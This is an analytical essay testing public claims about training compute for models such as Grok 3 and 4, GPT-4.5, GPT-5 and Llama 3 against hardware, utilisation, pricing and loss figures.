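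The hardware is a better test. Musk posted on 2 September 2024 that xAI had brought the 100,000 H100s online that weekend, as Fortune (2024) reported. Pretraining was over by January 2025, which leaves about four months. At 40% utilisation in BF16, the cluster could perform this many operations in three of them:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 7.8 million seconds = 3.1 × 10^26 operations

R&D World also gives a figure of about 200 million GPU-hours for Grok 3, or about 83 days on 100,000 chips. The table shows what each estimate would have required.

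| Estimate for Grok 3 | Days on 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation in BF16 | Utilisation needed in 200 million GPU-hours, BF16 | The same in FP8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 × 10^26 (10x) | 87 | 42% | 21% |
| 4.5 × 10^26 (15x) | 130 | 63% | 31% |
| 4.6 × 10^26 (Epoch AI) | 133 | 64% | 32% |

The lower estimate requires no unusual assumptions. In BF16, reaching the higher estimates would have taken either more than the four months available or utilisation well above the 54% that Patel and Nishball measured in benchmarks on a much smaller cluster. In FP8, xAI could have reached them easily. Whether 10x or 15x is more plausible therefore depends largely on the number format, which xAI has not disclosed.

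Extra chips probably don't explain the difference. xAI took another 92 days to double Colossus to 200,000 GPUs, so Nesov calculated that the added GPUs couldn't have been ready before early December. By then most of the pretraining should have been done.

On this evidence, 3 × 10^26 is the safer figure for Grok 3's pretraining, because it matches the only multiple that Musk explicitly applied to pretraining and works in either format. But 4.5 × 10^26 is entirely possible. The label "high-precision" seems too strong for that estimate, since the main alternative is a third lower.

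### What xAI showed for Grok 4

xAI launched Grok 4 in a livestream on 9 July 2025. An early slide showed the model's pretraining compute as equal to Grok 3's. It showed RL compute as ten times that of Grok 3 Reasoning, the version of Grok 3 that xAI had trained to reason, and as level with pretraining.

The slide had no values on its compute axis, and Lambert (2025), in *xAI's Grok 4*, warned readers not to treat the plot as precise. He also thought it would be wrong to conclude from it that RL was already running out of room to improve models. Nesov found even the claim of equal compute slightly ambiguous, although that is the slide's literal meaning.

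Other statements from the launch agree about RL but are vaguer about the baseline. xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) says that the company ran RL "at pretraining scale" on its 200,000-GPU cluster. That run used "over an order of magnitude more compute than had been used previously", but the post doesn't specify whether "previously" means by xAI or by anyone.

Jimmy Ba, an xAI co-founder, made the second claim explicitly. *xAI releases Grok 4, claiming Ph.D.-level smarts across all fields* (Buntz, 2025) reports him as saying that Colossus enabled ten times more RL compute than any rival model had used. It is hard to see how xAI could know this, since OpenAI hasn't published the RL compute of o3. The plausible values in the earlier table run from 10^24 to 6 × 10^25 operations. Ten times as much would be 10^25 to 6 × 10^26, a range that includes every serious estimate of Grok 4's RL compute.

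### How a tenfold increase in RL became "100 times"

Buntz also quotes Musk as saying that Grok 4 had "100 times more training than Grok 2", because Grok 3 and Grok 4 each took ten times as much training as the model before.

The slide shows why this doesn't work. It is easiest to count in units of Grok 2's training compute, taking the 10x for Grok 3 at face value and assuming for now that the slide compares operations:

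- Grok 3 used 10 units for pretraining. Its RL used 1 unit, since Grok 4's RL was ten times larger and equal to pretraining. The total is 11.
- Grok 4 used 10 units for pretraining and 10 for RL, so the total is 20.

Total compute therefore grew 1.8-fold from Grok 3 to Grok 4, and Grok 4 used 20 times as much as Grok 2. Musk's figure of 100 times comes from multiplying a tenfold increase in pretraining by a tenfold increase in RL. A factor of 20 puts Grok 4 at 6 × 10^26 operations, while a factor of 100 would put it at 3 × 10^27.

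Some reports of xAI's claim about Grok 4 left out which stage of training it covered. The Information wrote that xAI had spent ten times as much computing power on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, a newsletter article, says instead that training Grok 4 took more than ten times the processing power of training its predecessor. A reader who applied that ratio to Epoch AI's figure for Grok 3 would get more than 4.6 × 10^27 operations for Grok 4. In the LessWrong discussion of Grok 4, one commenter cited an estimate of 4 to 6 × 10^27. Nesov objected that a tenfold error equals almost two years of scaling, even at the industry's current rapid pace.

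xAI didn't have the hardware for anything close to "100 times". Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that a run of 10^27 operations would take at least 200,000 GPUs, and probably more. xAI had about that many, and 3 × 10^27 is three times as large. Since Grok 4's pretraining was no larger than Grok 3's, nearly all of the increase would also have had to come from RL, where utilisation is low. At 20%, the top of the range that Denain and Wu assume for RL, 200,000 H100s running in BF16 would need more than two years to perform 2.7 × 10^27 operations. xAI launched Grok 4 less than five months after Grok 3.

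xAI got some newer chips in 2025. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) count about 30,000 GB200s at Colossus that September, alongside roughly 200,000 H100s and H200s. If all the GB200s had been available for Grok 4, they would have added the equivalent of about 75,000 H100s in BF16, but the RL run would still have been more than a year too long.

### Equal operations or equal chip-hours?

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations, making it the largest known training run as of mid-2026. Nesov estimates about 4 × 10^26. Both figures are below the 6 × 10^26 that the slide implies if it compares operations. Nesov thinks it almost certainly doesn't, and interprets it to mean that xAI gave the two stages equal amounts of chip time.

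Chips perform fewer operations per hour in RL because they spend much of their time generating text. In one comment, Nesov put the difference at a factor of three or four. If three months of pretraining took 3 × 10^26 operations, three months of RL on the same chips would take about 9 × 10^25, for a total of 3.9 × 10^26.

In another comment he used a factor of five, which he took from xAI's prices. For both Grok 3 and Grok 4, xAI's API charged developers $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Processing input uses chips much as pretraining does, while generating output is more like RL. A provider pays for chip time, so the ratio of the prices may reflect how much longer the chips take to generate an output token than to process an input token.

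This is clever but rough, because prices also depend on competition and on what customers are used to, and a one-to-five ratio is common in the industry. RL also includes a learning phase that uses chips about as efficiently as pretraining does, so the gap should be smaller for the whole stage than for generation alone. The factor of three or four is probably the better of Nesov's two guesses.

| What the slide compares | RL operations as a share of pretraining | Total if Grok 3 was 10x Grok 2 | Total if Grok 3 was 15x Grok 2 |
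|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 100% | 6.0 × 10^26 | 9.0 × 10^26 |
| Chip-hours (RL 3–4 times less efficient) | 30% | 3.9 × 10^26 | 5.9 × 10^26 |
| Chip-hours (RL 5 times less efficient) | 20% | 3.6 × 10^26 | 5.4 × 10^26 |

Epoch AI's figure of 5 × 10^26 is near the middle of these totals, and the highest total is less than a third of 3 × 10^27. A tenfold increase in RL chip-hours at constant efficiency would have increased total operations by less than the 1.8-fold calculated above. In the last row, the total grows by only 18% from Grok 3 to Grok 4.

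The hardware doesn't rule out that RL used as many operations as Grok 3's pretraining, but it makes this less likely. To perform 3 × 10^26 operations of RL between the two launches, 200,000 H100s would have needed to average 12% of their BF16 peak for all 142 days. That rate is within the range Denain and Wu assume, but the cluster would have had no time for anything else, including experiments and serving Grok to users. Matching pretraining in chip-hours would have been much easier. If Grok 3's pretraining took 200 million GPU-hours, the full cluster could have done the same number of GPU-hours of RL in six weeks.

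xAI's prices give some support to the assumption that Grok 3 and Grok 4 used equal pretraining compute. Nesov noted that xAI charged the same for both models, which suggests that they are about the same size, and they may even share one pretrained model. If they do, Grok 4's total includes pretraining xAI had already done for Grok 3, and xAI added only the RL compute in 2025.

### The sixfold gain in efficiency

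xAI's post adds a complication. It credits new infrastructure and algorithms with increasing "the compute efficiency of our training by 6x". This could mean that the chips performed more operations per hour, that the model learned more from each operation, or some of both.

If the whole sixfold gain came from keeping the chips busier, ten times the RL operations would have required only 1.7 times the chip-hours. If the slide's tenfold increase was in chip-hours instead, RL operations would have grown up to 60-fold. And if the gain came from better algorithms, raw compute could have grown tenfold while effective compute grew 60-fold. xAI doesn't say how much of the gain came from infrastructure and how much from algorithms, so outsiders can't tell which of these cases is right.

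Musk's "100 times" is hard to defend as a claim about effective compute, even with xAI's sixfold efficiency gain. Multiplying all 20 units calculated above by six gives 120, which is close to 100, but xAI describes the gain as part of its work on RL, and half of the 20 units is pretraining on the same scale as Grok 3's. Multiplying only the RL by six gives 10 + 60 = 70 units if the slide compares operations, or 10 + 12 = 22 if it compares chip-hours and RL is five times less efficient. Musk also explained the number as two tenfold increases, which already give 100 without a factor of six.

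### Testing Epoch AI's resource estimate

Epoch AI has also estimated that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity and $490 million. Epoch scaled up known details of Grok 3's training by an assumed factor, and warned that xAI's statements are "often vague".

The electricity figure follows from the chip-hours. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Epoch AI multiplies this by 2.03 for the rest of the computing equipment, by 1.2 for cooling and power conversion, and by about three-quarters because chips draw less than their maximum on average:

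246 million hours × 0.7 kW × 2.03 × 1.2 × 0.75 ≈ 310 GWh

Epoch AI calculated the cost in two ways, once from rental prices of $1.90 to $2.20 per H100-hour and once from the depreciation of purchased chips plus electricity. Both gave $490 million. The agreement is a useful check on the prices but not on the amount of training, because both methods use the same estimate of how long the chips ran.

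The 246 million hours can be compared with Epoch AI's 5 × 10^26 operations. In BF16, the chips could have performed this many at full speed:

246 million × 3,600 seconds × 9.9 × 10^14 = 8.8 × 10^26 operations

The run would therefore have needed an average utilisation of 57%, which is too high even for pretraining alone. If half the hours went to RL at 20% utilisation, pretraining would have needed to reach 94%.

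Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the H100's FP8 peak as 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second, twice the BF16 figure. At that speed, the required average utilisation falls to about 29%, which is realistic. Epoch AI's explanation of the resource estimate doesn't mention a number format or a utilisation, but FP8 would make its numbers consistent. FP8 would also fit Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 3, which requires 32% utilisation in that format if the 200 million GPU-hours are right. Epoch AI may instead have estimated hours and operations separately, taking the middle of a wide range for each, without requiring the two to be consistent.

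FP8 doesn't fully reconcile the figures, however. If Grok 3 and Grok 4 each took 200 million GPU-hours to pretrain, only 46 million of Grok 4's 246 million are left for RL. That is less than a quarter of the pretraining time, whereas Nesov's reading of the slide requires the two to be equal. With 200 million hours for each stage, Grok 4 would have used 400 million H100-hours and about 500 gigawatt-hours, and cost roughly $800 million.

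Epoch AI's operation counts rise by only 9%, from 4.6 × 10^26 for Grok 3 to 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4, which is a smaller increase than on any of the readings above. The Grok 3 figure is from a list Epoch AI compiled in 2025 and the Grok 4 figure is a rounded one from 2026, so Epoch AI may have revised its Grok 3 estimate in between. Dividing one figure by the other is therefore not a reliable way to measure growth between the two models.

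### Grok 5 and other later models

Since Grok 4, xAI, which is now part of SpaceX and trades as SpaceXAI, has mostly described its models by number of parameters. In June 2026 it said that Grok V9-Medium had finished training with 1.5 trillion parameters, about three times as many as the Grok model then in use, according to Tech Times' *Musk's Big AI Week* (2026). If both models were trained on the same amount of data and used the same share of their parameters on each token, the new one would have needed about three times the pretraining compute. If it was also trained on three times as much data, it would have needed about nine times the compute.

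V9-Medium could be three times the size of one Grok model and still be smaller than an older one. At a third of 1.5 trillion parameters, the baseline would have 500 billion, far below any figure in circulation for Grok 4. The newsletter article on Grok 4 gives 1.7 trillion, Lambert quotes a rumour of 2.4 trillion, and Musk has implied 3 trillion.

SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5 in July 2026. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Musk promoted it as "faster, more token-efficient and lower cost" than comparable models, a shift in emphasis from scale to efficiency. The company trained it with Cursor, which had earlier announced a joint model with "10x more total compute". If Grok 4.5 is that model, the comparison was presumably with Cursor's own Composer 2.5, so it doesn't tell us how much more compute Grok 4.5 used than Grok 4.

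The best-known figure for Grok 5 is 6 trillion parameters, which Musk gave in November 2025. That is twice the size of the model underlying Grok 3 and Grok 4. In April 2026 he said that Colossus II, xAI's second large data centre, was training seven models at once, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion, but he didn't say which would become Grok 5. In its filing to go public, SpaceX promises only "multiple trillions of parameters", according to *xAI burned $6.4B last year* (2026). Grok 5 was due in early 2026, but in November Musk was still suggesting a wait of two or three months. *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, notes that xAI has not officially announced the model's final size, how many parameters it uses per token, or its training compute.

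If Grok 4's pretraining took 3 × 10^26 operations and Grok 5 uses the same share of its parameters on each token as Grok 4, pretraining a 6-trillion-parameter Grok 5 would take 6 × 10^26 operations with the same amount of data, or 1.2 × 10^27 if the data grew in proportion to the parameters. For 10 trillion parameters, the figures are 1.0 × 10^27 and 3.3 × 10^27. The highest of these estimates is more than five times the lowest, and none of them includes RL.

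The size of the data centres doesn't narrow this down much. The filing puts Colossus and Colossus II together at about 1 gigawatt. With Epoch AI's allowances for other equipment and cooling, that could power about 590,000 H100s, which would perform 2 × 10^27 operations in 100 days at 40% utilisation in BF16. Newer chips would perform more for the same power. But the company also uses the two sites to run Grok for its users, and 凤凰网 reports that Colossus II supplies computing power to Anthropic under agreements covering about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs.

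If SpaceXAI announces a multiple for Grok 5, it will matter even more than it did for Grok 4 which training stage the multiple applies to, because RL is no longer a small part of the total. Suppose the claim is "10x Grok 4", and Grok 4 took 3 × 10^26 operations for pretraining and between 6 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^26 for RL. A tenfold increase in RL alone would give Grok 5 a total of 9 × 10^26 to 3.3 × 10^27 operations. A tenfold increase in both stages would give 3.6 × 10^27 to 6 × 10^27.

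## Did GPT-4.5 use ten times the compute of GPT-4?

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025, almost two years after GPT-4, and people soon began saying it had used ten times as much compute as GPT-4. For the raw number of operations, that is probably right to within a factor of two. But OpenAI's staff used "10x" and "order of magnitude" to describe compute, efficiency and a goal, and the person who most plainly said that GPT-4.5 used ten times the compute no longer worked there.

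### Where the number came from

OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025), doesn't say how much more compute the model used than GPT-4. OpenAI wrote that "With every new order of magnitude of compute comes novel capabilities", which encourages readers to assume that GPT-4.5 used ten times the compute of GPT-4. The company also credited "scaling up compute and data, along with architecture and optimization innovations", so better methods contributed too, though how much is unknown.

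The "10x" that OpenAI put in writing that day referred to efficiency. In the system card, a safety report published with the model, OpenAI (2025) called GPT-4.5 its largest language model, "improving on GPT-4's computational efficiency by more than 10x". The same sentence began "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model". Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5*, reported that OpenAI deleted that line within hours, and Nathan Lambert noted in Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* that the updated card in the launch post didn't have it. Both focused on the word "frontier", and neither mentioned what happened to the efficiency claim. The introduction on the web page for OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card* has only the vaguer statement that the model "scales pre-training further".

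Kantrowitz (2025), in *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen*, asked Chen on launch day why GPT-4.5 wasn't called GPT-5. Chen replied that OpenAI follows the trend when it names models and can predict the effect of "an order of magnitude of improvement in the amount of compute", adding "and in efficiency improvements". He could have meant a factor of ten from compute and efficiency combined, which would be effective compute, or a factor of ten from each.

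In April 2025 (11 April, according to Thompson 2024), OpenAI released a recorded conversation with three members of the GPT-4.5 team. *GPT 4.5*, a page of annotated quotations from it, quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, explaining that the team had to train across several clusters because the compute they needed "was not available as part of one cluster". He said they were "aiming for another 10x jump", which describes a target for raw compute rather than a result. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, an automated summary of the conversation, describes the aim as a model "10 times smarter than GPT-4". Intelligence has no agreed unit, so this makes most sense as a claim about effective compute.

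The plainest statement about raw compute came from Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had left in early 2024. He wrote that GPT-4.5 "saw 10X more pretraining compute than GPT4", as quoted in *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* (2025). He specified the training stage and the baseline, and he was describing compute that had already been used. He also gave a rule of thumb that each half step in a GPT's version number means roughly ten times the pretraining compute. He was at OpenAI while the team was planning GPT-4.5, so he may have known the target firsthand. But he may also have applied his rule to the name, in which case his "10X" is not evidence of how much compute GPT-4.5 used.

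In news coverage, Fast Company Middle East's *OpenAI unveils its new GPT-4.5 large language model* then used a different baseline, reporting ten times the computing power of "its predecessor, GPT-4o". By Epoch AI's estimates for the two older models, ten times GPT-4o's compute would be 3.8 × 10^26 operations, compared with 2.1 × 10^26 for ten times GPT-4's.

### Raw or effective?

The dates help distinguish the two senses. According to Deciphr AI, the team began the project about two years before the recorded conversation and prepared for a year before training started. That puts the start of training around spring 2024, two years after GPT-4's.

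If "10x" meant effective compute, two years of better methods would account for most of the increase. Even at the slowest published rate of improvement, twofold a year, raw compute would have grown only 2.5-fold, to 5.3 × 10^25 operations. A cluster of 25,000 H100s could perform that many operations in two months in BF16 at 40% utilisation. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 older chips, so it is hard to see why a run of this size would have needed several clusters. Tootoonchian's remark therefore suggests that raw compute grew by much more than 2.5 times.

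A tenfold increase was feasible. With 100,000 H100s, 2.1 × 10^26 operations would take 61 days in BF16 at 40% utilisation, or 35 days in FP8 at 35%. FP8 is a real possibility, since the blog post *Hidden messages from OpenAI GPT 4.5 announcement* highlights a passage in the launch video about training aggressively in low precision. In FP8, the run would have used less than twice as many chip-hours as GPT-4 reportedly did, because each H100 does much more per hour than an A100. The tenfold claim would therefore not fit if compute were measured in chip time.

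The system card's claim of a more than tenfold efficiency gain is harder to interpret. It is unlikely to refer to the cost of running the model, because OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5, two and a half times GPT-4's original prices. It could refer to training, since a gain of that size over two years requires efficiency to grow at least 3.2-fold a year, which is within the published range. In that case, ten times the operations would have meant over a hundred times the effective compute. But the claim may also be a garbled version of a statement that GPT-4.5 used ten times the compute.

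Training could also have used more or fewer operations than the target. One participant in the recorded conversation recalled that the projected finishing time was at first something like two years, and came down as the team fixed problems during the run. Chen told Kantrowitz that OpenAI often stops its training runs, analyses them and restarts them. The total depends partly on whether OpenAI counts work that it later discarded.

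### The estimates side by side

The table converts the available estimates to operations and compares them with the usual 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4.

| Basis of the estimate | Operations | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's list, from test scores | 6.4 × 10^25 | 3 |
| Lambert's active parameters and data | 1.3 × 10^26 | 6 |
| Epoch AI's article, at $200 million | 1.4–2.0 × 10^26 | 7–10 |
| Karpathy's multiple | 2.1 × 10^26 | 10 |
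| Epoch AI's article, at $450 million | 3.2–4.6 × 10^26 | 15–22 |

The lowest figure comes from Epoch AI's test-score method, which is poorly suited to GPT-4.5. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned at the launch that the model "won't crush benchmarks", and its gains were very uneven. According to OpenAI, it answered 62.5% of questions correctly on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, compared with 38.2% for GPT-4o. On a multilingual test, the gain was only from 81.5% to 85.1%. Epoch AI takes the median of the estimates from all available tests, so a large gain in one area barely affects the result. If the true value were 2.1 × 10^26, the estimate would be off by a factor of 3.3, which is within the method's range of error.

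Epoch AI's list is also inconsistent about GPT-4.5. Its note on Claude Opus 4 groups GPT-4.5 with Grok 3 as "next-generation" models of similar scale, but the list's figure for Grok 3 is seven times the one for GPT-4.5.

Epoch AI's article of September 2025 implies far more compute, though it gives only costs. According to a note in the article, Grok 4 cost around $500 million to train, and GPT-4.5 was probably in the same range but slightly cheaper, which I have taken as $450 million. The main text uses $200 million for GPT-4.5's pretraining to illustrate an argument. The table converts these costs to operations at two rates. One is about 10^18 operations per dollar, based on Epoch AI's figures for Grok 4. The other is 7.2 × 10^17, based on an H100 rented at $2 an hour and running in BF16 at 40% utilisation. At either rate, even $200 million gives more than twice the operations in the list.

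Reasoning from the model's design, Lambert suggested that five times the parameters and twice the data would make ten times the compute, but warned that his numbers were "not based on any released numbers". His more detailed guesses imply a multiple of about six. He put GPT-4 at about 200 billion active parameters (those used on each token) and GPT-4.5 at about 600 billion. Compute depends on active parameters, so three times as many with twice the data gives 3 × 2 = 6 times the compute.

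Estimates that Kahn collected from outside experts put GPT-4 at up to 1.8 trillion total parameters and GPT-4.5 at perhaps 4 or 5 trillion, or 2.2 to 2.8 times as many. If both models use the same share of their parameters and the training data doubled, compute grew 4.4- to 5.6-fold, which is also less than tenfold. With Lambert's estimates of active parameters, a tenfold increase in compute would have required 3.3 times as many training tokens. OpenAI may have had difficulty finding enough new data, since a team member said in the recorded conversation that with GPT-4.5 they had become "much more data bound". But they could have trained on some of the data more than once.

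None of these estimates is strong enough to rule out the others. The best reason to estimate a multiple near ten is that OpenAI planned for it and, unlike Inflection AI or xAI, knew how much compute GPT-4 had used. Outsiders can only estimate GPT-4's compute, so the same uncertainty applies to GPT-4.5. If GPT-4 used 1.5 to 3.4 × 10^25 operations, ten times as much is 1.5 to 3.4 × 10^26.

### What the losses add

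OpenAI's pretraining losses, published in November 2026, are another clue. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, 0.904 for GPT-4o and 0.876 for GPT-4.5. By Karpathy's rule, compute rose tenfold from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and tenfold again from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, but the loss fell by 0.08 in the first step and only 0.034 in the second.

Some slowing is normal. On a power law, equal multiples of compute shrink the distance to the floor E by equal proportions, so each step is smaller than the last. For the two steps to have been equally large, the floor would have to satisfy

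(0.99 − E) / (0.91 − E) = (0.91 − E) / (0.876 − E)

Solving for the loss floor gives E ≈ 0.85. But a later OpenAI model reached a loss of about 0.76, so the floor can't have been that high unless better data or methods have since lowered it. Taken at face value, the losses imply that GPT-4.5 was a smaller step in effective compute than GPT-4 had been.

If the tokenizer changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, that conclusion may not hold. With the same invented 5% difference as before, the losses of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 become 1.04 and 0.96 on the new scale. With a floor of zero, the first step then lowers the loss by 8.1% and the second by 8.5%, so the two steps are about equal.

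The test text is OpenAI's own code, which may also put GPT-4.5 at a disadvantage, because OpenAI promoted the model for its general knowledge and writing. Raschka expects some future pretraining gains to come from choices such as how much code to include in the training data, and OpenAI may have trained GPT-4.5 on relatively little code.

Even a perfect series of losses would give only the effective compute multiple, and OpenAI hasn't published the efficiency gain in a form that would let readers convert it to the raw one. The losses do make it less likely that GPT-4.5 combined ten times the operations with ten times the efficiency, because its loss, even after the tokenizer correction, fell much less than that combination should have produced.

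### How version numbers stopped being a guide

In the recorded conversation, a member of the team said that OpenAI had "used the convention of each major number of GPT as a 100x increment". Written as a formula, the convention is

compute multiple = 100^(difference in version number)

If a full version number means 100 times the compute, half a version means the square root of 100, or 10 times, which is Karpathy's rule. This convention fits the past reasonably well. GPT-3 is usually estimated to have used 3.2 × 10^23 operations and GPT-4 2.1 × 10^25, about 66 times as many.

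The link between version number and compute was already doubtful for GPT-4.5. Two former OpenAI employees told Kahn that the company originally intended the model to be GPT-5, but that it never showed a big enough improvement across the board. Chen said its performance matched what the trend predicted for a "4.5". If the former employees are right, OpenAI might have called the same model GPT-5 had it turned out better, and under the convention that name would have implied a hundred times GPT-4's compute.

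For later models, the formula gives absurd results. Thompson's timeline has six numbered releases in the eleven months after GPT-5, ending with GPT-5.6 in July 2026. By the formula, GPT-5.6 would have used 16 times the compute of GPT-5, while the field's average increase is 4.4-fold a year. GPT-6 would use 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, or 2.1 × 10^29 operations, which would take a gigawatt of H100s running in BF16 almost 30 years. The version numbers also don't follow the order of release, since GPT-4.1 came out after GPT-4.5.

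The version number now seems to reflect how much better a model is. Epoch AI found dramatic gains from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and again from GPT-4 to GPT-5, on the tests that mattered in each period. OpenAI achieved the second set of gains without a hundredfold increase in training compute, and possibly with less compute than it used for GPT-4.5.

### Did GPT-5 use less than GPT-4.5?

Epoch AI thinks this is very likely. Its article says developers used to spend about 100 times as much on pretraining as on post-training. From around September 2024, new RL methods made it worthwhile to spend more on post-training. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer cut pretraining roughly tenfold and still get the same performance. In its example, a model with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could be matched with $20 million and $2 million, about a ninth of the total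 cost. Epoch AI warns that the tenfold estimate is based on limited data and that the saving varies between benchmarks.

This explains how OpenAI could have beaten GPT-4.5 with less compute, but not why it didn't apply the same methods to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI was short of time. RL needs many experiments and carefully designed tasks, and a larger model takes longer to attempt each task. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and people had been expecting a GPT-5 since late 2023. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve, though Epoch AI gives this less weight because OpenAI could have distilled a large model into a small one.

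The claim covers only the final training run. Epoch AI expected OpenAI's total spending on research and development compute to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute overall.

The argument gives a plausible reason for OpenAI to have used less compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, but it doesn't measure how much OpenAI used. A rough calculation shows that the comparison depends on how much compute o3's RL took. The calculation assumes that GPT-5 had the same pretraining as GPT-4o, 3.8 × 10^25 operations, and ten times the RL of o3, an increase that Ord thought would fit the two models' results. The earlier range for o3's RL, 10^24 to 6 × 10^25 operations, then gives GPT-5 a total between 4.8 × 10^25 and 6.4 × 10^26. With o3's RL at 6 × 10^24, the total is 9.8 × 10^25, about half of what GPT-4.5 used if the "10x" is right. The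 top of the range is higher than any estimate for GPT-4.5 in the table.

Epoch AI's conclusion that GPT-5 very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5 also fits poorly with its own list. If GPT-4.5 had used only 6.4 × 10^25 operations, GPT-5 could easily have exceeded that with a moderate amount of reinforcement learning. The conclusion is therefore more consistent with one of the higher estimates for GPT-4.5.

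### GPT-6

In the same article, Epoch AI predicted that OpenAI would train GPT-6 on far more compute than GPT-5, and most likely on more than GPT-4.5. It expected this because RL compute was nearing the point where it could keep growing only if total training compute grew too, and because OpenAI was about to get many more chips. It thought that shortages of good pretraining data and of RL tasks could slow this growth.

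OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, judging by the launch video's date in *GPT 6*, a log of news about the model. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits years of research and big bets on pretraining, RL and alignment. That is consistent with growth in both main stages of training, but a "big bet" could as easily be a new method as a larger run. OpenAI's pretraining losses have fallen much faster since early 2026. This also fits the forecast but doesn't confirm it, for the same reasons that losses can't show how many times GPT-4's compute GPT-4.5 used.

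The forecast looks cautious given OpenAI's hardware. Altman said that OpenAI would have well over a million GPUs online by the end of 2025, although Epoch AI expected this to include older types. A tenth of that number in GB200s, running in BF16 at 40% utilisation, could repeat a run of 2.1 × 10^26 operations in 24 days. OpenAI could therefore have exceeded GPT-4.5's compute without much difficulty. But it probably had enough chips to do so with GPT-5 too, and Epoch AI argues that it chose not to.

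## What can be inferred from statements by Google, Meta and other developers?

Meta once published a compute multiple that anyone can check. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the company wrote that it had pretrained its largest Llama 3 model with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, "almost 50×" more than the largest version of Llama 2. It also gave the amount of data for both:

Llama 3.1-405B = 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion = 3.8 × 10^25 operations

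Llama 2-70B = 6 × 70 billion × 1.8 trillion = 7.6 × 10^23 operations

The ratio is 50. Using Epoch AI's two estimates for Llama 2-70B, it is 45 based on the model's size and data, assuming 2 trillion tokens instead of 1.8 trillion, or 49 based on chip-hours. No other multiple of this size claimed by a leading developer holds up as well.

Meta trained both models, so it didn't have to guess how much compute either one used. It also specified the unit, the stage of training and the exact baseline. Its post-training was fairly simple and didn't include large-scale RL, so a multiple for the whole of training would have been almost the same. The hardware figures are also consistent with the claim. Meta used up to 16,384 H100s, each of which performed about 400 trillion operations per second in the main phase. At that rate, pretraining would have taken 67 days.

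Even here, a claim about data would have been less clear than the claim about compute, because the ratio depends on whether data is measured in tokens or characters. Llama 3 trained on 8.7 times as many tokens as Llama 2, but its tokens are longer, averaging 3.94 characters on a sample of English text, up from 3.17. For English, Meta could have said that Llama 3 trained on almost eleven times as much text.

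### Google's numbers before Gemini

Google researchers also used to publish such multiples. The appendix to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), a paper mostly by Google researchers, puts the company's PaLM model at 2.5 × 10^24 operations, "roughly 8x the computational budget of GPT-3". It lists 3.14 × 10^23 for GPT-3, so the ratio is 7.96. This comparison with a competitor's model was possible because GPT-3's size and data were public. Inflection AI had no such figures for GPT-4 when it claimed to have used "40%" of that model's compute.

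The appendix covers several other models from Google and its sister lab DeepMind. PaLM's token count below is the one that its compute implies.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Multiple of GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.14 × 10^23 | 1 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 325 billion | 5.46 × 10^23 | 1.7 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 674 billion | 5.54 × 10^23 | 1.8 |
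| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.34 trillion | 5.63 × 10^23 | 1.8 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | about 770 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 8 |

A smaller model can take more compute to train than a larger one. LaMDA has about a fifth fewer parameters than GPT-3 but used 76% more operations, because Google trained it on more than twice as many tokens. Chinchilla is a quarter of Gopher's size and used slightly more compute. If a developer says that a new model is "larger" or "smaller" but says nothing about the data, readers can't tell whether compute rose or fell.

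### Bounds from "more" and "less"

If a developer says that a model used more compute than model A, then A's compute is a lower bound. "Less than model B" gives an upper bound. When A and B are both known, the two statements bracket the new model:

A < new model's compute < B

The natural single guess is the geometric mean, √(A × B), which can be wrong by at most a factor of √(B/A).

Suppose Google had disclosed only that LaMDA, one of the models in the table, used more compute than GPT-3 and less than PaLM. A reader would then guess √(3.14 × 10^23 × 2.5 × 10^24), or 8.9 × 10^23 operations, which could be off by a factor of at most 2.8. LaMDA's true figure is 5.54 × 10^23, so the guess is 1.6 times too high. Guesses for Gopher and Chinchilla from the same two bounds would have been about as accurate. This is better than many estimates from test scores, and the developer only has to disclose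 two comparisons.

Only one of the two statements, though, is not enough to support a guess. Gopher and PaLM both used more compute than GPT-3, but Gopher used 1.7 times as much and PaLM used 8 times as much. Bounds can also be combined only when they point the same way. If C used more than B, and B used more than A, then C used more than A. But if C and A both used more than B, we can't tell which of C and A used more.

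An uncertain anchor makes the bound uncertain too. To be safe, an analyst should use the low end of A's range for a "more" claim and the high end of B's range for a "less" claim. (A bound that the developer gives in operations, like Anthropic's "under 10^26", needs no anchor at all.)

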